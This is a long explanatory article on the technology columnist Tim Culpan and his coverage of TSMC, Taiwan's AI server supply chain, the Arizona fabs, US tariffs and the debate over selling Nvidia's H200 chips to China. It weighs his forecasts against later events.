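# Tim Culpan on TSMC, China and AI chip controls

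## Tim Culpan's career and the industry he covers

Tim Culpan is a technology columnist in Taipei. He mainly covers the Taiwanese industry that builds much of the world's computing hardware, above all Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, or maker of chips that other companies design. He also writes about the American effort to keep the best artificial-intelligence chips out of China. Ghost Island Media, a Taiwanese podcast network that interviewed him for the Computex trade show in June 2026, said he had spent 25 years in Taiwan and 18 at Bloomberg, first as a technology reporter and then as a columnist.

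Culpan's Bloomberg columns covered much more than chips. In columns that the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat republished in 2022, he wrote about Twitter's bots and a leak from a Shanghai police database. In another, he complained that the CHIPS Act, the American subsidy programme for chip factories, largely ignored the country's real semiconductor leaders.

He left Bloomberg in 2024. While still working there, he had opened a Substack page and, in *Welcome to Tim Culpan's Substack*, promised perhaps one email a month. He expected to keep it free for a while because his job limited his outside work. A month after announcing his departure, he said in *So, here we are* that he had shared the link only to keep in touch and had no plans for a newsletter. Readers had signed up anyway, and many had pledged money. The newsletter was first called *Tim Culpan's Position*, the name listed in the directory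 Reletter, and later became Culpium. He also signed a contract with Stanford University Press for a book on Taiwan's technology companies, which he announced in *Introducing "The World's Smallest Superpower"*.

Culpium stopped publishing in February 2025 and, apart from a short post in May, did not resume until late that year. In spring 2026, Culpan and Jon of Asianometry started *Supply Chained*, a podcast about the history of supply chains and how they produce today's technology.

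### How Culpium works

Most Culpium posts carry a label in square brackets. "Opinion" marks a column, and "Exclusive" marks news that Culpan typically gets from unnamed people in the supply chain. His early reports on production at TSMC's Arizona factory were of this second kind, and Software Engineering Daily's *TSMC and the Geopolitics of the Chip Industry with Tim Culpan* introduced him to listeners in November 2024 partly on the basis of those reports.

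The labels are at best a rough guide to which pieces rely on confidential sources. Culpan put "Exclusive" on the announcement of his own book and on a tutorial about public sales filings, neither of which needed a confidential source. Unnamed sources also appear in his opinion columns. In *How a TSMC Tax Would be a FAFO Move for the US*, an opinion piece of February 2025, he wrote that the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn was expanding production of Nvidia's GB200 servers in Texas that year, citing "my sources". Readers cannot check a statement like that when it appears, but later news is consistent with this one. By June 2026, Culpan told Ghost Island Media, Foxconn was saying that it made more AI servers in the United States than anywhere else.

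On his return in 2025, Culpan set out an editorial policy in *Culpium is Back* (Culpan, 2025). He ruled out "press-release journalism", meaning copying what readers can find elsewhere, and said he would not pad a few points of news with pages of background. He promised analysis backed by data or examples. He also reserved the right to float ideas, some of which, he warned, "might just suck". This matters when scoring his forecasts, because a suggestion he is trying out should be read differently from a report he attributes to sources.

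Culpan told Ghost Island Media that at Computex he goes from booth to booth and asks every engineer much the same questions: what they worked on in the past year, what is new, what gave them trouble and what they expect to be discussing a year later. Companies with similar products are next to each other, so after five or six conversations he knows what the industry's problem is that year, such as heat. He reads share prospectuses himself instead of using AI to summarise them, because he thinks the interesting part is often implied rather than stated.

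### "TSMC Built a Bamboo Ladder"

Culpium won early recognition from the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA), which runs the region's best-known journalism prizes. A Culpium column received an honourable mention for opinion writing in the regional and local group, behind a winner from Singapore's *Straits Times*, according to SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2025).

The column was *TSMC Built a Bamboo Ladder. Trump Might Yet Shake It*, which Culpan wrote in late 2024, between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration. It concerns a lawsuit in which Deborah Howington, a human-resources executive at TSMC in California, accused the company of favouring East Asians. A dozen other plaintiffs joined her. Culpan replied that the charge of racism rested almost entirely on TSMC's preference for Mandarin speakers. He argued that language is not race, and said he had met TSMC employees of other races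 who spoke fluent Mandarin. The company also had a practical reason for the preference, because engineers from Taiwanese universities had perfected the production recipes and had to teach them to American colleagues.

He also criticized TSMC. Non-Taiwanese employees told him they felt left out, and he called it "pretty darn stupid" to sideline people over language when the company was short of engineers.

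The title plays on the "bamboo ceiling", the barrier to promotion that Asian Americans describe. By some accounts it helped keep Morris Chang from the top job at Texas Instruments. Chang later founded TSMC in Taiwan, where thousands of Taiwanese engineers built careers. Culpan saw in this a dilemma for the incoming president. Trump would have to accept that TSMC may hire whomever it thinks best if he wanted to end diversity programmes, but telling companies to "Hire American" would in effect put him on the plaintiffs' side. Culpan advised letting "TSMC be TSMC", including its poor personnel practices, because America wanted the technology.

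The legal distinction between language and race is weaker than he made it sound. American employment law can also prohibit a neutral-looking requirement that disproportionately excludes one group, unless the job needs it, and the presence of a few fluent outsiders does not settle whether such a requirement is lawful. His practical argument about training is stronger, but it applies more easily to engineers who learn from Taiwanese colleagues than to a human resources executive. He gave no figures on hiring or turnover, only the impression that more non-East Asians leave.

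### From a chip design to a server

Culpan writes his columns for readers who already know who does what in making an AI computer. The process starts with chip designers such as Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) train and run most AI models, and Apple, which designs the processors in its phones. Neither owns a fab, or chip factory. Stratechery's *Chips and China* points out that fabs cost a great deal to build while each additional chip costs very little. An owner therefore needs enormous volume to earn the money back, and a foundry, which makes chips for other companies, can get that volume from many designers at once. Culpan told Ghost Island Media that in the 1990s young firms such as Nvidia and Qualcomm could not get production capacity from companies with their own fabs and turned to TSMC.

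TSMC prints the design onto a 12-inch disc of silicon, the wafer, using one generation of its process, which engineers call a node. Before the chips can be used, TSMC or a specialist such as ASE has to test the wafer, slice it into chips and package them. For an AI chip, packaging includes joining the GPU to stacks of fast memory. The packaged chip then goes onto a circuit board with other parts to form a module. Nvidia sells modules more often than bare chips. Gigabyte assembles modules, Delta Electronics makes the power supplies, and King Slide makes the metal runners that let a technician pull a heavy tray out of its cabinet.

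Finally, Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron or Wiwynn assembles everything into a rack. Culpan told Ghost Island Media that the finished rack is nine or ten feet tall, weighs about a ton and costs seven or eight million dollars, with power cables, data cables and tubes of cooling liquid packed into a tight space.

The whole sequence takes years. In *Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data*, a guide he published in March 2026, Culpan gave rules of thumb for how far each stage runs ahead of the finished product:

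| Stage | Time before the final product | Examples of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of the fab begins | 36 months | United Integrated Services |
| Equipment moves in | 24 months | ASML, Applied Materials |
| Chip production starts | 12–18 months | TSMC |
| Packaged chips and other components | 6–12 months | TSMC, ASE |
| Module assembly | 3–6 months | Gigabyte |
| Final assembly | 0–6 months | Foxconn, Wistron, Wiwynn |

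New kinds of product take longer, he added, because every company in the chain is still learning.

In the Ghost Island Media interview, Culpan said that Taiwan now has "control over the whole end-to-end" of the AI hardware boom. His earlier writing supports a narrower claim. When he launched an index of the industry in April 2026, in *Introducing the World's Most Powerful AI-Buildout Tracking Tool*, he acknowledged that Taiwanese companies are not players in DRAM, the main type of computer memory, or major suppliers of chipmaking equipment. The leading GPU designers are American. Taiwanese companies do nearly all the manufacturing between the design and the finished rack, though they do some of it in Mexico, Vietnam and Texas.

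### Foxconn and the server makers

Culpan wrote in *There's a Whole Lot of Taiwanese AI Winners Not Called TSMC*, an opinion column of March 2026, that "Nvidia makes nothing". He wanted readers to stop treating the manufacturers as secondary to Nvidia. He cited sales for January and February 2026, when Wistron sold $10.3 billion more than in the same two months of 2025 and Foxconn, whose listed name is Hon Hai, sold $8.4 billion more. Foxconn's revenue for the two months rose 25 percent to $42 billion.

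Those numbers can mislead, as Culpan explained in the same column. A client such as Nvidia or Apple typically chooses the parts for its product. The assembler buys them with its own money, builds the device and bills the client for everything. It either marks up the parts or passes them on at cost and charges a fee per unit, and some contracts combine the two. A large share of Foxconn's revenue is therefore the price of other companies' components, which makes revenue a poor guide to Foxconn's profit, though a good one to how much hardware is being shipped.

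Much of the hardware that the US imports from Taiwan also arrives already assembled. In his February 2025 column on tariffs, Culpan counted $10 billion of stand-alone chips among US imports from Taiwan in 2024, against $22.6 billion in the category that includes GPUs, modules and subsystems and $23.6 billion of partly or fully assembled systems. Trump was then threatening a 100 percent tariff on Taiwanese chips. Culpan argued that if the tariff also covered modules, building servers in Texas would stop making economic sense, and Foxconn and its rivals might do the final assembly in Taiwan, Mexico or Vietnam instead. Trump did not carry out the threat in that form, so the argument was never tested.

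Culpan thinks Taiwanese companies build in the United States mostly to serve their customers' political interests. He told Ghost Island Media that American chief executives want to tell Washington they are investing at home, so they press their suppliers to invest there. The suppliers put up the money, and the American companies promise to buy.

Culpan also sees Taiwan's electricity supply as a limit. The island imports almost 98 percent of its energy and shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. When Taiwan's premier said there would be no shortage before 2032, Culpan answered that generating enough power is only half the job, because the state utility, Taipower, often fails to deliver it reliably. He distrusts Taipower too much to favour a return to nuclear energy and would prefer more wind power. He thinks the government undermined wind development by requiring developers to buy from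 local industry.

Culpan, who studied economics and finance at university, launched the Culpium AI Supply Chain Index (CASCI) in April to follow the server makers more closely. Taiwan requires every listed company to publish its monthly revenue by the tenth of the following month. Culpan takes the figures of about three dozen companies that earn a significant part of their revenue from AI, then weights and smooths them so that TSMC and Foxconn do not dominate the index. Because the companies report worldwide sales, a server made in Houston counts as much as one made in Taiwan. He has said that the OECD and the US Federal Reserve use the same techniques, but the index is proprietary and outsiders cannot reproduce it from what he has published.

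The index rose for the tenth month in a row in June 2026, to 140.9 points. Yet Culpan (2026), in *AI Server Makers are Under Strain, CASCI Data Shows*, warned that server assembly was growing at its slowest pace in at least six months while chipmaking sped up, and that unsold parts might start to pile up. Foxconn had just reported a 40 percent jump in quarterly sales, more than analysts expected, and said that AI demand was still growing, according to Fortune (2026). The two accounts are compatible, since sales can grow quickly even as their growth slows. Culpan also noted that the measure is flawed because some assemblers had begun to let clients buy the components themselves, which lowers the assembler's revenue even if it builds just as many servers. He judged that this explained only part of the slowdown.

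The worry eased in July, when the index rose to a record 145.3. Culpan (2026) reported in *AI Server Growth Rebounds After Months of Weakness, CASCI Data Shows* that server assembly had picked up again and that shortages of parts other than memory were now holding suppliers back. One rebound does not prove that the June warning was wrong, but it suggests that a couple of weak months in this series are a poor basis for predicting a glut.

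### The export controls of October 2022

Export controls are rules that require a company to obtain a government licence before it sends certain goods or services abroad. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed a broad set of them on China's advanced chip industry. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) said they targeted chips smaller than 16 nanometres and covered the finished chips, the equipment to make them and the people with the skills to develop them. Finished AI chips, though, needed a licence only if they exceeded two limits, one on computing performance and the other on the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia cut the data speed of its first models for Chinese customers under the rules, the A800 and H800, so that they did not need a licence. The US Commerce Department said it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy or manufacture high-end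 chips with military uses. The rules had to cover both buying and manufacturing, because if they had only blocked sales of Nvidia's GPUs, China might have ordered similar chips from TSMC or imported the machines to make its own. Washington has since changed the rules several times, including which Nvidia chips China may buy.

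## TSMC's market power and its factories in Arizona

American limits on foundry work matter because companies that want the most advanced chips have almost no alternative to TSMC. That position earns TSMC large profits and makes it a target for politicians in Washington. In *A $65 Billion Unprofitable Monopoly*, a December 2024 column in Culpium, Culpan argued that TSMC was trying to look less like a monopoly, partly by describing its market more broadly and perhaps also by losing money in the United States.

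### The monopoly argument

In 2024 TSMC began using a broader definition of its industry, which it called "Foundry 2.0". The usual definition covers only foundries. TSMC's also includes packaging, testing, the making of masks (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern), and companies such as Intel that manufacture their own designs. It leaves out only memory. On 2023 figures, the new definition enlarged the market from $115 billion to $250 billion. TSMC's sales of about $70 billion therefore made up 28 percent of the market instead of about 61 percent.

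Culpan called this a "pretty snazzy way" to play down dominance without changing the business. A regulator would not have to accept it, because competition authorities usually define a market by what customers could switch to, and Nvidia cannot have its GPUs made by a testing company or by a foundry that makes only older nodes.

Regulators also look at pricing power. No rival sells comparable wafers at a price one could check, so Culpan used gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, as a rough measure. TSMC's gross margin was above 53 percent. He also cited a Reuters investigation that found TSMC had cancelled a discount for Intel after Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, repeatedly described reliance on Taiwan as a security risk.

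Culpan oversimplified the law when he wrote that having no credible competition is not a crime but being a monopoly is. An American company that wins a monopoly with a better product commits no offence. The government has to show that the company gained or kept its power by shutting out rivals. Deliberate losses could make TSMC's position worse, since courts can punish a dominant company for pricing below cost to keep a competitor out.

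Culpan inferred the losses from what TSMC told investors. Management expected its overseas fabs, mainly in Arizona and in Kumamoto, Japan, to take two to three percentage points off gross margin in 2025 and for some years afterwards. Culpan put the cost at around $2.5 billion a year, assuming 5 percent growth from 2024 revenue of about $90 billion. Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, had calculated that the overseas fabs might be earning almost no gross profit. Management agreed that these fabs were much less profitable but would not say whether they lost money. Operating costs have to be covered out of gross profit, so Culpan concluded that Arizona was "almost certainly unprofitable".

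Culpan forecast that TSMC's leading-edge capacity in the United States would lose money into the 2030s. A fab's owner pays for the equipment at the start and charges the cost against earnings over several years, as depreciation. A new fab therefore carries its heaviest costs while output is still low, but can become very profitable once the machines are written off. TSMC planned to scale up new Arizona fabs in 2025, 2028 and 2030, so each would start losing money at about the time the one before it began to earn some. In a footnote, Culpan allowed that the first fab might be profitable by about 2030, but said it would no longer be leading-edge by then.

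### What the Arizona fabs have earned

TSMC Arizona, the subsidiary that owns the fabs, lost NT$14.3 billion in 2024, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2025 Overseas Split* (2026). In its 2025 accounts, TSMC reported a net profit of NT$16.1 billion, or about $500 million, for the subsidiary. Culpan had expected the first fab to lose money for "a few years".

TSMC's Arizona operation first made a profit in the first quarter of 2025, only months after volume production began, according to *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that drew on the website Wccftech. In the second quarter of 2026, the Arizona operation's revenue passed NT$40 billion and its profit was a little under NT$19 billion, more than its profit for all of 2025.

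The forecast was wrong even with the footnote taken into account. Culpan suggested that the first fab would become profitable in 2030, and it did so about five years earlier. The fab makes N4 chips, which were already a generation behind TSMC's best in 2025. But if that means the fab doesn't count as leading-edge, then TSMC had no leading-edge capacity in America that year, and the forecast would not have applied to anything.

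His general point about new fabs fits TSMC's sites outside Arizona better. TSMC's Kumamoto fab lost NT$9.8 billion in 2025, more than twice its loss in 2024. The company's two Chinese sites, which make much older kinds of chip on mostly written-off equipment, together earned NT$39.2 billion. Unlike Kumamoto, Arizona had more orders than it could fill. TrendForce cited a report in Mirror Media, a Taiwanese magazine, that Nvidia, Apple, Google and Microsoft had booked all of Arizona's capacity.

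It is harder to tell how profitable the American fabs are for TSMC as a whole. The parent company bought NT$67.1 billion of goods from the Arizona subsidiary in 2025, a little under 2 percent of group revenue. Even if those chips had earned no gross profit, they would have lowered the group's gross margin of roughly 60 percent by only about one point. TSMC had warned that its overseas fabs together would lower the margin by two to three points, and Kumamoto is too small to explain the difference. Either the overseas fabs lowered the margin less than the company forecast, or other parts of the group bear some of the cost of manufacturing abroad. The price at which Arizona sells to its parent also affects how much of the profit each records.

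The 2026 figures are also hard to reconcile with TSMC's statements to investors, which still say that chips cost more to make overseas. The figures imply that Arizona keeps nearly half its revenue as net profit, about the same as the 48.3 percent TSMC reported for the whole company in the last quarter of 2025. Higher prices for American-made chips, which management had said it would charge, may cover part of the extra cost.

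Culpan's suggestion that TSMC might welcome losses as political cover has held up worst. The group's gross margin had risen to 66.4 percent by the third quarter of 2026, despite a slight fall that Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed to larger shipments of new 2-nanometre chips. A margin that high makes it unlikely that TSMC is trying to hide its pricing power.

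Later fabs may still fit his pattern. The second Arizona fab is due to start volume production in 2027, when its depreciation will begin to reduce the subsidiary's profit. However, TSMC publishes one profit figure for the whole subsidiary, so the first fab's earnings could hide losses at a newer one.

### Apple, Nvidia and the shortage of wafers

Culpan was early to report which companies were using TSMC's Arizona fab. He reported in September 2024 that it was making Apple's A16 phone processor, and in October that AMD, which designs processors and GPUs, would follow. In January 2025, in Culpium's *Apple Doubles Down with Second Chip at TSMC Arizona*, he added an Apple Watch chip to the list, said AMD's Ryzen 9000 processor was now in production and placed Nvidia "in the queue". The first part of the fab was running at about 10,000 wafers a month, and he expected 24,000 once the rest was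 ready.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, visited the Arizona site in October 2025 and announced that it was making Nvidia's AI chips, which Culpan described as official confirmation of "what we already knew". TSMC has since named Apple and AMD as customers for its American production, but that does not confirm each product. Culpan was only "99% sure" which Apple Watch chip was made there, and he had to correct the codename he first gave for AMD's chip.

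In his next large exclusive, *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* (Culpium, January 2026), Culpan reported that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, had visited Apple the previous August to announce its largest price rise in years. Culpan's sources also told him that Apple was no longer guaranteed capacity in TSMC's fabs and had to compete for it. He wrote that Nvidia had probably been a bigger customer than Apple in at least one or two quarters of 2025.

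That last estimate was too cautious. After TSMC published its annual figures, Culpan calculated that Nvidia had bought $23.3 billion of its output that year and Apple $20.7 billion. TSMC does not name the customers in such figures, so matching them to Nvidia and Apple is an inference, but TrendForce also reported that Nvidia had overtaken Apple and accounted for 19 percent of TSMC's revenue. The claim that Apple lost its guarantee still relies on Culpan's unnamed sources.

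AI chips strain TSMC's capacity partly because they are large. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. A phone processor takes up roughly 100 square millimetres, and a big GPU die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer, roughly 800. Allowing for incomplete dies at the round edge, one wafer holds about 640 phone processors or 65 GPU dies. Defects widen the gap. If a process leaves an average of one random defect per ten square centimetres, about 90 percent of the phone chips will have none, but only about 45 percent of the GPU dies. Designers can rescue some flawed GPUs by switching off the damaged parts, but Nvidia's Blackwell GPU needs two large dies.

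TSMC cannot add capacity quickly. It usually builds a new fab for each new node and keeps the old one running, and construction takes two to three years. Wei told investors that the $52 billion to $56 billion TSMC planned to spend in 2026 would add nothing to output that year.

Culpan's February 2026 Culpium article *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* reported that the shortage had reached N2, TSMC's newest process. TSMC was urging clients to apply for N2 production as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027. Few large allotments remained for the next two years, though customers could still book. Clients normally tell TSMC how many wafers they need each quarter, receive an allocation and pay to secure it about six months before manufacturing begins. Production and packaging take another four to six months. Chip designers therefore have to commit up to a year before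 delivery, and the lengthening queue meant they had to commit even earlier.

Later statements by TSMC fit this account but do not confirm the booking dates. Morales (2026), in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*, reported that Wei told shareholders in June 2026 that meeting demand would take a long time. Wei also promised to keep prices stable, so TSMC was not charging as much as the shortage would have allowed.

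Some critics blamed TSMC for the shortage. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, said it was unwilling or unable to expand fast enough for Nvidia. Culpan called this "wrong, and unfair", because TSMC bears most of the risk if demand falls. In 2024 it spent over 33 percent of its revenue on property and equipment, compared with 15 percent at Google's parent Alphabet and 2.5 percent at Nvidia. Depreciation made up 45 percent of TSMC's cost of revenue and only 5.7 percent of Nvidia's. If AI spending collapsed, TSMC would still have to pay for its fabs, while Nvidia would be left with unsold stock.

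Demand in 2026 turned out closer to what Evans had in mind. In January, TSMC expected revenue to rise by nearly 30 percent that year. By October it expected about 44 percent and had raised its spending plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. TSMC had underestimated its market, but that does not make its caution unreasonable, since Culpan's point was about who pays if the boom ends.

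### Intel and the threatened tariff

Intel is the main American candidate to compete with TSMC, and Culpan has been sceptical of it. In a footnote to his December 2024 column, he wrote that Intel might be its own biggest threat. The column said that TSMC would face real price competition if Intel succeeded with its next two processes, 18A and 14A. He thought it more likely that Intel would pose no real risk to TSMC Arizona but would keep arguing that America needs domestic chips for its security. He thought this argument would help make TSMC a monopolist, because it narrows the market from advanced chips everywhere to advanced chips made in the United States.

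The Trump administration took a 10 percent stake in Intel in August 2025. Intel said the government was paying $8.9 billion, which was below the market price, according to a report by Kif Leswing quoted in *US Government Takes 10% Stake in Intel*. Of this, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and the rest came from a programme for secure chips. The Chip Letter, an industry newsletter, pointed out that this was not new money and compared the deal to shoplifting.

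Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, nevertheless defended the government's stake in Intel as the least bad option. According to TBPN's *Intel Theories*, he considers it intolerably risky for the United States to have no plausible way of making its own chips, even if allies can make them. The stake also gives the government a reason to keep Intel's foundry business alive. That matters to chip designers, who take a great risk in moving to a manufacturer that might soon leave the business.

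Culpium was on its long break at the time. Culpan's earlier doubts were about whether Intel could match TSMC in the next few years, so they don't directly address Thompson's argument for insurance against losing access to Taiwan. Even a weak Intel might be worth keeping for that. But government ownership cannot give Intel a competitive process or customers. Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who was optimistic about the deal, told TBPN that Trump would have to "browbeat them some real customers".

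Culpan's low opinion of TSMC's rivals also shaped his case against Trump's proposed 100 percent tariff on Taiwanese chips. In February 2025 he accepted that tariffs sometimes work. India had taxed imported electronics to bring assembly home, but it already had workers, factories and several companies able to expand. He wrote that the CHIPS Act had given the United States much of the policy it needed for a similar effort, and that any benefit from a tariff would owe a good deal to Joe Biden. But for the most advanced chips America had only TSMC, and he warned against pretending that Intel or Samsung was "anywhere near close" in technology or capacity.

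A tariff would raise prices for American companies before it created another supplier. If Intel passed on the full cost, the price of a processor that TSMC makes for it in Taiwan would rise from $256 to $512. Some of AMD's data-centre processors would cost more than $20,000. TSMC would suffer less because its customers could not switch to another supplier.

Supporters of a tariff saw the same dependence as a reason to impose one. The Washington Times (2025) described the tariff threat as a way to break up what critics called a virtual monopoly. Culpan suspected that Trump mostly wanted TSMC to "kiss the ring" and promise more investment. He advised Wei to make a vague pledge, not to worry much about keeping it and, if necessary, to repeat old plans. He also suggested bringing forward 3-nanometre production in Arizona and skipping 2-nanometre chips in favour of the next node.

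Much of this soon happened. On March 3, 2025, Wei stood beside Trump at the White House and promised another $100 billion. The announcement appears to have delayed the tariff, according to the US-Taiwan Business Council's *Trump, Tariffs, Taiwan & Chips*. TSMC later brought forward the start of 3-nanometre production in Arizona from 2028 to the third quarter of 2027 and kept 2-nanometre chips in its plans. In January 2026, Focus Taiwan cited foreign reports that Taiwan had negotiated a cut in the general US tariff on its goods from 20 to 15 percent in exchange for more TSMC capacity in the United States.

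Culpan was right about what Trump would accept. The outcome also gives some support to making the tariff threat, which drew a large pledge without the damage Culpan feared from an actual tariff. It is unclear how much the threat changed TSMC's plans, since the company attributes its expansion to demand from American customers.

### The growing pledges and the spin-off forecast

The "$65 billion" in Culpan's title is now a small part of what TSMC has promised. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) traced how the total grew:

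| Announcement | Planned US investment | What TSMC planned |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | The original Arizona project |
| April 2024 | More than $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four more facilities |
| December 2026 | $365 billion | A further $100 billion, with no published spending schedule |

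Wei announced the latest increase on December 4, 2026, at the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of the Phoenix campus. EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) reported that TSMC's most recent formal statements still used the figure of $265 billion, while a White House release the day after the groundbreaking used $365 billion.

Actual funding is far smaller than the headline totals. By the end of 2025, TSMC had invested about $21 billion in its Arizona subsidiary, which had also drawn $10.9 billion under TSMC's guarantees. The totals are therefore a poor measure of what exists in Phoenix, but because construction is slow, the gap does not mean that TSMC will break its promises.

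Culpan also expected American pressure to change who owns the factories. In January 2025 he thought it "highly probable" that TSMC would eventually spin off its Arizona business. TSMC would control all of the new company at first, but might later list the shares in New York and gradually reduce its stake, while licensing its technology and management to the business. He also thought Washington might use TSMC's accidental production of Huawei designs to extract more from it. When Trump threatened the tariff a few weeks later, Culpan wrote that he might have to shorten his timeline for the spin-off.

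Culpan's forecast had not come true by the end of 2025, when TSMC still owned 100 percent of TSMC Arizona. Wei's remarks in October 2026 made it look less likely. He said that TSMC was considering Texas as a second American location and discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk. Ownership and other terms were open, he said, but TSMC would have to run any such plant. Culpan set no deadline, so his forecast could still come true. But TSMC Arizona was already a separate, wholly owned company when he made it, so only a sale of shares to outsiders would prove him right.

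Some analysts think Taiwan's chip industry also acts as a "silicon shield" that deters a Chinese invasion. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argued that chip cooperation with the United States could strengthen the shield by deepening America's interest in the island's security. A writer in the Taipei Times called the shield a myth in June 2025, because Washington had wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, decades before the island became a major chip producer.

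## Whether the United States should sell Nvidia's AI chips to China

Culpan thinks the United States should not sell China powerful AI chips. He made his case in Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* in December 2025, just after Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Steelmanning a view means building the strongest version of it. Culpan took the idea from Ben Thompson's defence of the government's stake in Intel, a deal that Culpan also opposes.

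### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on chip exports to China, but the Trump administration halted its export without warning in April 2025. Chinese companies that had built systems around the chip were left exposed, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of the Chinese debate by Georgetown University student analysts Wang and Delach. The administration reversed the decision in July. The same month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied any wrongdoing.

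On December 8, 2025, the administration approved sales of the much stronger H200, on condition that the US government receive 25 percent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set out the terms on January 15, 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS previously presumed it would refuse a licence for such a chip, but it now judges each application on its merits. The seller has to certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as it ships to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory also has to test samples before export. The easier treatment covers only users inside China, so BIS still presumes refusal if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre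 abroad.

Beijing then did much to delay the trade. In January, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, and the government told technology companies to halt their orders, according to *Export Controls*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Beijing also authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 of the chips, but Wang and Delach found that the companies had not used those approvals to place orders. The US State Department caused further delay in February by pushing for tighter terms. Howell wrote that Nvidia did not expect meaningful shipments in the near term.

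### The case for selling

Culpan built his steelman mostly from the arguments of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, and added to them. Huang resigned as the company's president and chief executive in November 2026, and the board reinstated him on November 23, according to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The board had opened an inquiry, which continues, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. It said it was confident, based on advice from senior levels of the US government, that his return posed no security risk.

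Culpan argues that although Xi Jinping sets a direction, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are private businesses that want the best tools they can get. They will buy Nvidia's GPUs if they can, and otherwise they will buy from Huawei, Cambricon or MetaX. Those companies' chips are worse, but every Chinese buyer would be at the same disadvantage. The orders would pay for research and new equipment, helping the Chinese suppliers improve and slowly catch up. Nvidia can hold back their progress by taking their customers.

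Developers build whole AI systems around CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its GPUs. Moving those systems to another company's chips takes work and sacrifices much of their speed and efficiency. If China's AI industry standardised on CUDA, Washington could threaten to withdraw it whenever Beijing caused trouble. Culpan wrote that the threat alone might make Beijing more cooperative.

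His last point in favour was that Chinese companies are going to spend billions of dollars a year on chips, and the United States would gain if an American company received that money.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, made a similar case but saw a time limit. In *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), it argued that there was a "window of opportunity" to keep China dependent, because Chinese demand for the H200 was strong and developers who have changed platforms once may not want to change back. ITIF opposed the 25 percent charge because chipmakers could have spent that money on research.

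Thompson also supported the decision. He wrote on Stratechery that it had "effectively unwound the Biden era chip controls" and was "a return to longstanding U.S. policy". Before October 2022, Washington had generally let China buy better chips as the technology advanced, as long as China stayed some way behind. But Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written about the H20, said that relations had changed too much since 2022 to return to the earlier policy, and that keeping China dependent on American technology did not fit with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

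### Would dependence on Nvidia last?

Culpan first replied that in 25 years of covering the industry he had never seen a foreign company establish "an unassailable position" in China. He said Chinese companies worked hard to replace foreign ones in everything from cars to pharmaceuticals, and Beijing helped push the foreign companies out once local ones could take their place.

This is a good reason to doubt that Nvidia would dominate China forever, but the case for selling doesn't depend on permanent dominance. A company that loses the market after ten years has still taken ten years of revenue from its local rivals. Cars are also a poor comparison, because a driver who changes brands doesn't have to rewrite software. Microsoft's Windows is a closer comparison to CUDA, and it still ran most of China's desktop computers in 2025, despite years of official support for local replacements.

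Some Chinese commentators were less confident than Culpan that the country could end its reliance on Nvidia. One of them, Wu Zihao, warned that dependence on its ecosystem "may prove impossible to reverse", according to ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*. An interview in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had already accused Nvidia of using CUDA to lock in customers. But these fears ended up supporting Culpan's argument, because a government that foresees dependence can keep its companies from falling into it. Beijing acted even earlier than his pattern would suggest, discouraging purchases while Chinese companies still wanted the chips and local suppliers could not match them.

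The leverage is also weaker than it sounds, because GPUs already in a Chinese data centre, and the CUDA software installed on them, keep working after Washington stops sales. A cut-off would hurt gradually, as companies went without new chips, updates and support. Washington may also be able to use the threat only once. It cut off the H20 in 2025, and the state newspaper *Economic Daily* later argued that temporarily loosening the rules could not repair the lost trust.

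Temporary dependence could still be worthwhile if China got few enough chips in return. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had the computing power of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, its predecessor, but more memory, so the 400,000 that Beijing authorised would have added roughly a fifth. That is a substantial increase for a rival, but 400,000 is far fewer than the millions of chips that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said would risk upending the AI race if sold. Carnegie expected much milder effects if Washington limited the numbers and used each shipment as leverage.

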